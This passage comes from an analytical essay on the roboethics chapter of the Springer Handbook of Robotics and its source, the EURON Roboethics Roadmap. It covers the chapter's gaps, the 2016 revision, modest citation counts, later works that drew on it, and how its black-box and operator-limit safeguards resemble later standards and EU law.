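- breakdowns of surgical robots, which can be fatal
- "size, cost, functionality"

The list includes cost twice. Dexterity appears among both the problems and the benefits, since surgical robots can restore it. Perhaps the idea was that keyhole surgery reduces dexterity and a good robot restores some of it. All five problems are technical or financial, although a fatal breakdown is also a moral matter. The list omits informed consent, privacy and confidentiality, though all three are among the thirteen principles and came from bioethics, where they are central.

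A list with only cost and dependability on it would not prompt an engineer to think about the problems that consent raises. *Stories for Robot Ethics Education* (Desousa, Fichtner and colleagues, 2021), a student project that drew on the Handbook's chapter on robot ethics and on later medical literature, points out that patients may not know how new a surgical robot is or how little evidence there is about its risks. Surgeons may also have a conflict of interest, because being an innovator helps their careers or because the hospital has already paid for the robot and the training.

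The omission of implants and augmentation is even stranger. Veruggio had named them among the urgent problems that justified a human-centred ethics, and the entry describes exoskeletons and links between devices and the brain. The general part of the Roadmap even includes good questions about them from work by Wagner, Cannon and Van der Loos, such as when a device that makes up for a missing function becomes an enhancement, and whether some technologies are unacceptable even if they could do both. The entry's list of problems includes none of this. The entry sensibly recommends forming a committee with "bioethics people", and such a committee would probably have noticed the gaps quickly.

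The chapter may have corrected some of this. The part of its reference list that seems to cover health care includes a 2007 article by Van der Loos in a healthcare ethics journal, and an article on neuroethics appears earlier in the list. Both would be natural sources for a fuller discussion of implants. They are much weaker evidence that the chapter discusses consent and privacy, because an author can easily cite a healthcare ethics journal without discussing either.

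### One problem in several places

Unpredictable behaviour is a problem in four of the eight fields: humanoids, service robots, networked robots and military robots. Liability comes up in three. Veruggio attributes the unpredictability to robots acting as a team in the networked field and to learning in the other three. The remedies differ more than the causes. Those for humanoids are operator limits and a black box, while networked robots need better fault-tolerance standards. For military robots, where an unpredictable action could kill someone, the remedies are public debate, more awareness among researchers and working groups on international rules. The five safeguards are explicitly for commercial robots, so it isn't clear that they apply to military ones.

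Sorting by field also puts the same robot in more than one place. Some fields are defined by the robot's shape (humanoids), others by its location (outdoor robots), how it communicates (networked robots) or its purpose (military robots). Robots that assist the elderly are in both the service entry and the health care entry. An engineer who looks them up under service robots will find privacy, liability and the mental health of lonely people, but would have to look under health care to find cost and dependability.

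This is especially awkward because Veruggio wrote that the Roadmap grouped together fields that raise similar problems where robotics meets society. A taxonomy organized that way would have had one entry for machines that learn after delivery and another for machines that collect personal data. The group instead adopted a classification made for planning research.

Organising the taxonomy by field suits engineers, because they work in fields. A designer of surgical robots is more likely to look up surgical robots than "unpredictability". Veruggio also says that humanoids combine nearly all the characteristics of other robots and therefore raise nearly all the problems, so the first entry, on humanoids, can serve as a general one. This helps readers who start at the beginning, but people rarely read a handbook that way.

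A grid of fields and themes would keep the advantages of both. Desousa and colleagues put 11 kinds of robot on one axis and 12 ethical themes, such as accountability, safety and non-discrimination, on the other, and wrote questions where they crossed. Reading along one theme shows how the same problem changes between a factory and a home. Empty cells show which themes haven't yet been considered for a kind of robot, and a cell for surgery and consent would have made the Roadmap's omission hard to miss. The full grid is bulky, though, with 132 cells, and not all of them produced a useful question. For their website the students went back to presenting the material by kind of robot, eight in all, which suggests that fields are useful for presenting the problems, even if they don't help much in finding them.

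Some problems raised in the general discussion are missing from the entries. The use of military robots against populations that have none was first among the urgent problems in Veruggio's argument for putting people first, but the military entry doesn't list it. The general discussion also includes the gap between rich and poor in access to technology, which is in none of the eight lists of problems.

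### No ranking, and the authors' reply

None of the lists ranks its problems. In the education and entertainment entry, the worry that technology may "prevail over creativity" has the same standing as the safety of children's toys. The lists also don't help when principles conflict. Veruggio recognised that this can happen, and wrote that a code of conduct should include guidance for reconciling principles. His examples are collective guidelines that threaten an individual's moral autonomy, and public demands for accountability that threaten a profession's autonomy. For that guidance he referred readers to the UNESCO declaration, under which each principle is to be considered in the context of the others. This is decent advice, but it is too general to settle how much a home robot's black box should record.

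The chapter has a one-page section on bringing different principles into line. The closest passage in the Roadmap is about harmonising ethical principles across the world, so the section may be more about agreement between cultures than about choosing between privacy and safety.

Veruggio and Operto replied in advance to most of these complaints. They describe the Roadmap as an "Open Work", a directory of topics and issues that events would develop further, and they wanted parliaments, laboratories, industry, schools and the media to take part. They say it isn't a list of questions and answers, because there are no easy answers, and they repeat that it isn't a declaration of principles.

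This is a good answer to the charge of incompleteness. It also partly excuses the lack of a ranking, since the 50 or so contributors had no mandate to decide for everyone else how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth. But they could have pointed out the conflicts without settling them, and an open directory can still be better arranged. The reply is also hard to reconcile with a list headed "principles to be followed", and with the abstract's claim that the taxonomy identifies the most "evident/urgent/sensitive" problems. Picking out the most urgent problems is a kind of ranking, and the authors don't explain how they did it.

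The reply is weaker for the chapter than for the Roadmap. Veruggio could update the Roadmap whenever someone found a gap, but readers of the printed handbook had to wait eight years for the next edition.

### Coeckelbergh on right and good

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh objected to the method itself in *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009), where he criticises what he considers the common approach to roboethics. He argues in part that philosophers spend too much effort on whether robots have minds or could be moral agents. This criticism applies to other work, and Veruggio and Operto, who had set such topics aside as premature, would have agreed with much of it. But he also names the Roadmap as typical of an "applied ethics" approach, to which he has two objections.

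Coeckelbergh has two objections to applied ethics. The first is that it judges interactions between people and robots by external criteria. Someone who thinks that paying for sex is wrong will conclude that sex robots are wrong, without learning anything about how people live with them. The second is that it asks only about right and wrong, and so limits ethics to what might go wrong. Coeckelbergh also wants to ask, "what if all goes right, is it still good to live with these robots?"

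He proposes instead to begin with people's experience of robots, including how robots appear to them, and to ask whether living with robots contributes to a good human life. To answer this, he draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities, which includes health, imagination, affiliation and play. He warns against using the list as a fixed standard, because a robot might change what play is.

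The objection about outside criteria applies more to the Roadmap's description of itself than to the taxonomy. The health care entry omits consent, which it would have included if Veruggio's group had applied the thirteen principles. The problems in the taxonomy came mostly from the participants' own contributions and from documents, and in many entries it is hard to see that any principle was applied.

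The point about the good life is more damaging. The taxonomy does list benefits as well as problems, but it asserts them without examining them. For example, Veruggio counts it as a benefit that a robot toy can play the role of "friend" or "brother" for an only child. Coeckelbergh would want to find out whether that is good for the child, and it might not be, even if the toy is safe, reliable and private. Veruggio does ask psychologists to monitor the effects of robot toys on children, but he doesn't say what a good effect would be.

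Coeckelbergh's question matters most for toys, companions and care robots, and much less for a hacked network or a factory arm. He limits his own proposal to personal robots, but even there his approach would miss some problems. A family might be happy with a companion robot without knowing that it sends recordings of them to its manufacturer, and studying their experience wouldn't reveal this. Asking PAPA's question about what people must reveal, and with what safeguards, would expose it. Coeckelbergh seems to accept this limit, since he concludes that his approach could "usefully complement" the existing ones.

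## The 2016 revision and the chapter's use as a reference

### What changed in the second edition

The second edition of the Handbook came out in June 2016. Roboethics is again the last chapter, now number 80, on pages 2135 to 2160, and George Bekey joined Veruggio and Operto as an author. Bekey, a roboticist, had written a textbook on autonomous robots and co-edited *Robot Ethics*, the 2012 collection that includes Veruggio and Abney's essay. According to Siciliano (2017), in *Second edition of Springer Handbook of Robotics*, the editors teamed up authors who had never worked together. Bekey and Veruggio were at least acquainted, and the revision cites four essays from Bekey's collection.

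The revision is exactly as long as the original, but its headings and references suggest that the content changed quite a bit. The last three rows are approximate because they are based on the titles of the works cited.

| | 2008 chapter | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 26 | 26 |
| Numbered sections | 16 | 12 |
| Length of the taxonomy | about 8 pages | about 9 pages |
| References | 70 | 66 |
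| Works on war and weapons | 2 | 10 |
| Works on privacy | 0 | 2 |
| Works on building morality into machines | 6 | 1 |

Only about a third of the references carry over. The new ones on war include several articles by Noel Sharkey, a critic of armed robots, and Asaro's argument for banning autonomous weapons. They also include a book by Ronald Arkin, who thinks engineers could make such weapons obey the laws of war. Both works on privacy are by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, and one is about drones.

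The 2016 revision omits most of the literature on machine ethics, including the works by Floridi and Sanders and by J. Storrs Hall, as well as the heading "What is a Robot?" Two of the four views of robots came from these authors, so the revision may no longer present all four. That would fit Veruggio's insistence in 2010 that roboethics is human ethics. Arkin's book is the one clear exception, since it is about putting ethical constraints into a weapon's software.

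The 2016 revision adds two short sections, one on legal issues and one on getting "from ideals to rules". It also adds the Wingspread Statement on precaution and the American engineers' code to the reference list. The list includes a book on the quality of life edited by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, but nothing by Coeckelbergh, who had used Nussbaum's ideas to criticise the Roadmap. There is no sign that the authors answered that criticism.

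The taxonomy is still based on the Roadmap, though the revision includes newer material, such as robot sales statistics from 2014. The abstract dates the revision to nine years after the debate on roboethics opened, which would be 2013 if counted from the 2004 Sanremo symposium, so some of the text was probably a few years old when it was published.

It is unclear whether the revision added consent and privacy to the health care entry, which had left them out. The references no longer include Van der Loos's article on healthcare ethics, but Van der Loos co-wrote the Handbook's chapter on rehabilitation and health care robots, which has a section on safety, ethics, access and economics. The chapter on socially assistive robots also has a section on ethics. An engineer looking up either kind of robot would probably reach these sections before chapter 80.

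The revision also comes with three videos: an introduction to roboethics, one on prostheses and one on military robots. Cody (2017), who interviewed the editors for the publisher, reported that the Handbook's team had its videos peer reviewed and released them under an open licence. Anyone can therefore watch and reuse them, although Springer sells the text.

### No third edition so far

The 2016 edition was still the newest in 2026. Springer's page for Siciliano and Khatib's handbook marked it "Latest edition" in November 2025, and a bookseller's listing from June 2026 showed nothing later. Springer does not seem to have announced a third edition.

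The same two editors and Marcelo Ang also prepared the *Encyclopedia of Robotics* (Ang, Khatib and Siciliano, 2026), which Springer scheduled for January 2026 at about 4,000 pages. Its short A-to-Z entries cover "socio-ethical" matters among others, and it is meant to complement the Handbook, not replace it. Anyone who uses the taxonomy today is therefore working from a 20-year-old classification whose revisions are at least ten years old.

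### Is the chapter a standard reference for engineers?

The Handbook as a whole has a strong claim to be a reference work. Trajkovski reviewed the first edition for *Choice* in February 2009 and rated it "Essential" for readers from graduate students to professionals. By November 2025 Springer counted 3,188 citations of the second edition and more than seven million accesses. In an article promoting the publisher's books, Cody wrote that the Handbook's readers ranged from roboticists to ethicists and members of the European Commission. Like the first edition's awards, this evidence concerns the whole Handbook rather than the roboethics chapter.

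Both versions of the chapter have modest citation counts. In June 2026, Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit DOIs and reference lists, showed 70 citations of the 2008 chapter and 43 of the revision, or about four a year for each. If Springer's citation total for the second edition includes citations of single chapters, its 80 chapters average about 40 each, so the revision would be close to average.

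Crossref counts only references that publishers deposit and that it can match to the right DOI. An author who cites the whole Handbook adds nothing to the chapter's total. More importantly, an engineer who reads the chapter before designing a product usually publishes nothing about it, so low counts are better evidence about scholars than about practising engineers. The counts can also overstate the chapter's influence, because a passing mention counts as much as a paper that relies on the taxonomy throughout.

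The chapter's use in teaching is harder to establish because citation indexes rarely include course syllabuses. The best example is the 2021 student project by Desousa and colleagues, who used the Handbook's chapter on robot ethics to build their grid of questions. Teachers also had alternatives, such as Tzafestas (2015), a roboethics textbook explicitly intended as a supplement in robotics courses.

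Araiza-Illan and colleagues put the teaching of responsible robotics among the most urgent gaps. This would be a little surprising if engineers were already learning the subject from a standard text. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the standard handbook for roboticists has a chapter on ethics. There is little evidence that many engineers rely on the chapter.

### What later authors took, and from which text

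The clearest use of the chapter is in *Roboethics* (Kopacek and Hersh, 2015), part of an engineering book on international development and sustainability. Kopacek and Hersh found early approaches based on Asimov's laws of robotics too limited. They preferred the "more general definition" from Veruggio and Operto's 2008 text because it can cover the wider effects of robots on society, and they suggested extending it to the environment and other species. The Roadmap had already listed threats to other forms of life among the problems of outdoor robots, so the extension would mostly bring the definition into line with the Roadmap's taxonomy.

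Callari, Oostveen and colleagues (2023), in *Where Are We At?*, reviewed research on the ethics of human-robot collaboration and used the four views of robots as their coding frame. They credit the views to a 2014 article by Steffen Steinert and a 2017 reprint of Veruggio and Operto's 2006 article, and do not cite the chapter.

The views also changed along the way. For Veruggio and Operto they were rival answers to the question of what robots are, so that one person might see a surgical robot as a mere machine and another might see it as a moral agent. Callari and colleagues mostly use them to sort robots into groups:

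- Factory robots and many military robots are "mere machines".
- Care robots and companions have an ethical dimension, largely because people respond to them emotionally.
- Self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and autonomous weapons are moral agents, because they can make decisions without human intervention.
- The new species is still science fiction, apart from early work on robots with living tissue.

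This is convenient for a literature review, but it loses Floridi's point that something can do good or evil without having a mind. It also puts autonomous weapons in two groups, since the authors discuss them under machines as well.

The review is more useful for showing what the Roadmap missed about factories. Callari and colleagues add the risks that people who work beside robots will suffer anxiety and burnout, and that managers will use the robots' data to monitor workers' performance. Both risks matter more now because these robots share a workspace with people, while older industrial robots mostly worked apart from them.

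Other authors also cite the 2006 texts. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo credits the Roadmap with the taxonomy and the three attitudes of roboticists, though the attitudes came from Daniela Cerqui. Capurro, in *The Quest for Roboethics*, credits Veruggio with coining the word "roboethics" and cites a text from 2006.

Tzafestas (2018), in *Roboethics*, repeats Veruggio's 2010 definition and the three attitudes. Tzafestas also repeats the four views, but replaces the view of robots as a new species with one of robots as deserving moral consideration. The book divides the field into medical, assistive, social, war, car and cyborg ethics, much as the Roadmap sorted problems by kind of robot. Unlike the Roadmap's health care entry, the medical part covers consent, beginning with the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment.

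Price is a likely reason for this pattern. The Handbook's second edition costs $269 as an e-book, while the Veruggio Roadmap, Veruggio's conference paper on it, and the Veruggio and Operto article are free online. The 2006 texts also came first, and authors usually credit an idea to its earliest source. In this small group of works, only Kopacek and Hersh clearly rely on the chapter, so most of the influence that people might attribute to it probably belongs to the Roadmap and the 2006 article.

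### The Dagstuhl roadmap

The "Roadmap for Responsible Robotics" by Araiza-Illan and colleagues makes the same point about citations. It resulted from a seminar in September 2023 and appeared in the *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* in December 2025, 22 years after the magazine printed Galván's article on technoethics. The December 2025 issue also included a guest editorial, "Robot Ethics", by Torresen, Laschi and colleagues.

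The 31 authors name the EURON Roadmap as a forerunner and date it to 2007, but the work they cite for it is Veruggio's conference paper from December 2006. They also mention the Handbook as a place where articles on ethics have appeared, citing the whole 2016 edition rather than either version of the chapter.

They organise their roadmap by values and responsibilities. Robots should respect people's dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety, and should promote trust, justice, accountability and sustainability. They derive three further requirements from these values: transparency, understandability and predictability. Most of the text covers these one at a time, and the only application it discusses at length is self-driving robots in warehouses and factories.

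Unlike the older taxonomy, which scattered unpredictable behaviour over several entries, this arrangement lets the Dagstuhl authors treat predictability once and in more depth. In one example, they compare two systems that tell a vehicle where it is:

- One works 99% of the time but never detects its own failures, so the vehicle unknowingly relies on a wrong position 1% of the time.
- The other works only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures, so the vehicle is unknowingly wrong about 0.1% of the time.

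The less accurate system is ten times safer in this respect, although the authors expect that the more accurate one would be easier to publish. Designers of surgical robots, delivery robots or drones could use this lesson, though those working on surgical robots will not find an entry on surgery.

The authors also do some of the ranking that Veruggio and Operto avoided. They list 12 urgent gaps, with who should fill each one and roughly when, then eight less immediate gaps and eight open questions. But they don't rank the values themselves. Deciding between conflicting values is on the urgent list, yet they expect progress on it only in the long term. They are not much further along on this problem than the Roadmap was in 2006.

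They also acknowledge that the group did not cover law and that most of its members came from rich Western countries. Veruggio's "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines still seems a long way off.

### What became of the black box and the operator limits

The black box and the operator limits on autonomy, two of the Roadmap's five safeguards for humanoids, now have close counterparts in standards and law.

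Standards bodies began with general guidance. The British standard BS 8611, published in 2016 and revised in 2023, describes how designers can identify ethical hazards and assess their risks, much as they would with physical hazards. In 2019 the IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guideline that drew on more than 250 experts. Araiza-Illan and colleagues mention both right after the Roadmap and the Handbook, as later steps in the same discussion, but this sequence doesn't show that either document borrowed from the Roadmap.

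A later IEEE standard on transparency, P7001, is closer to the black box. Araiza-Illan and colleagues cite it for the idea that people should be able to ask a robot why it did something and get a clear and truthful answer. They also propose record-keeping for robots' makers as well as for robots. Before a prototype goes into public spaces, they say, an independent organisation should verify it in seven ways, including practical tests with stored data and a software review.

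Cars were regulated first. Since 2021 a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has required a recorder that logs when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, which can include robots, to log events automatically and to let a person interrupt them, for example with a stop button. These duties will not apply before August 2027 to AI built into regulated products.

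The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closest to what Veruggio proposed. It has special rules for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

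The regulation improves on the Roadmap by fixing the machine's task and space, a limit that engineers can build and inspectors can check, unlike the Roadmap's condition for limiting autonomy. It also partly settles the conflict between recording and privacy, which the humanoids entry had ignored, by allowing the recorded data to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies. An employer could not use those records to check on staff.

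Such rules can still miss some risks, including the one from the clinic's lifting robot. Its faster lift was part of its task and stayed within its usual space, so that limit would not have prevented the injury. A cap on speed or force might have. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, gives maximum forces and pressures for contact with different parts of the body. But it was written for industrial robots and healthy workers, and a patient with a weak shoulder would need lower limits.

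Military robots are the largest exception. The AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military use, and the Roadmap had proposed its safeguards only for commercial robots. Callari and colleagues found broad agreement in the literature that humans must supervise and control military robots of every kind, but this agreement is not binding on militaries.

None of this shows that the Roadmap influenced the law. The UN regulation and the two EU laws do not cite it, but laws rarely cite academic work, so this is only weak evidence that it had no influence. The ideas also had obvious sources elsewhere. Aircraft, which Veruggio used as a comparison, had carried flight recorders for decades, and factory machines had emergency stops long before anyone used the word "roboethics". Veruggio's group was early in recommending both for humanoids, but legislators could easily have arrived at them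 without reading the Roadmap.
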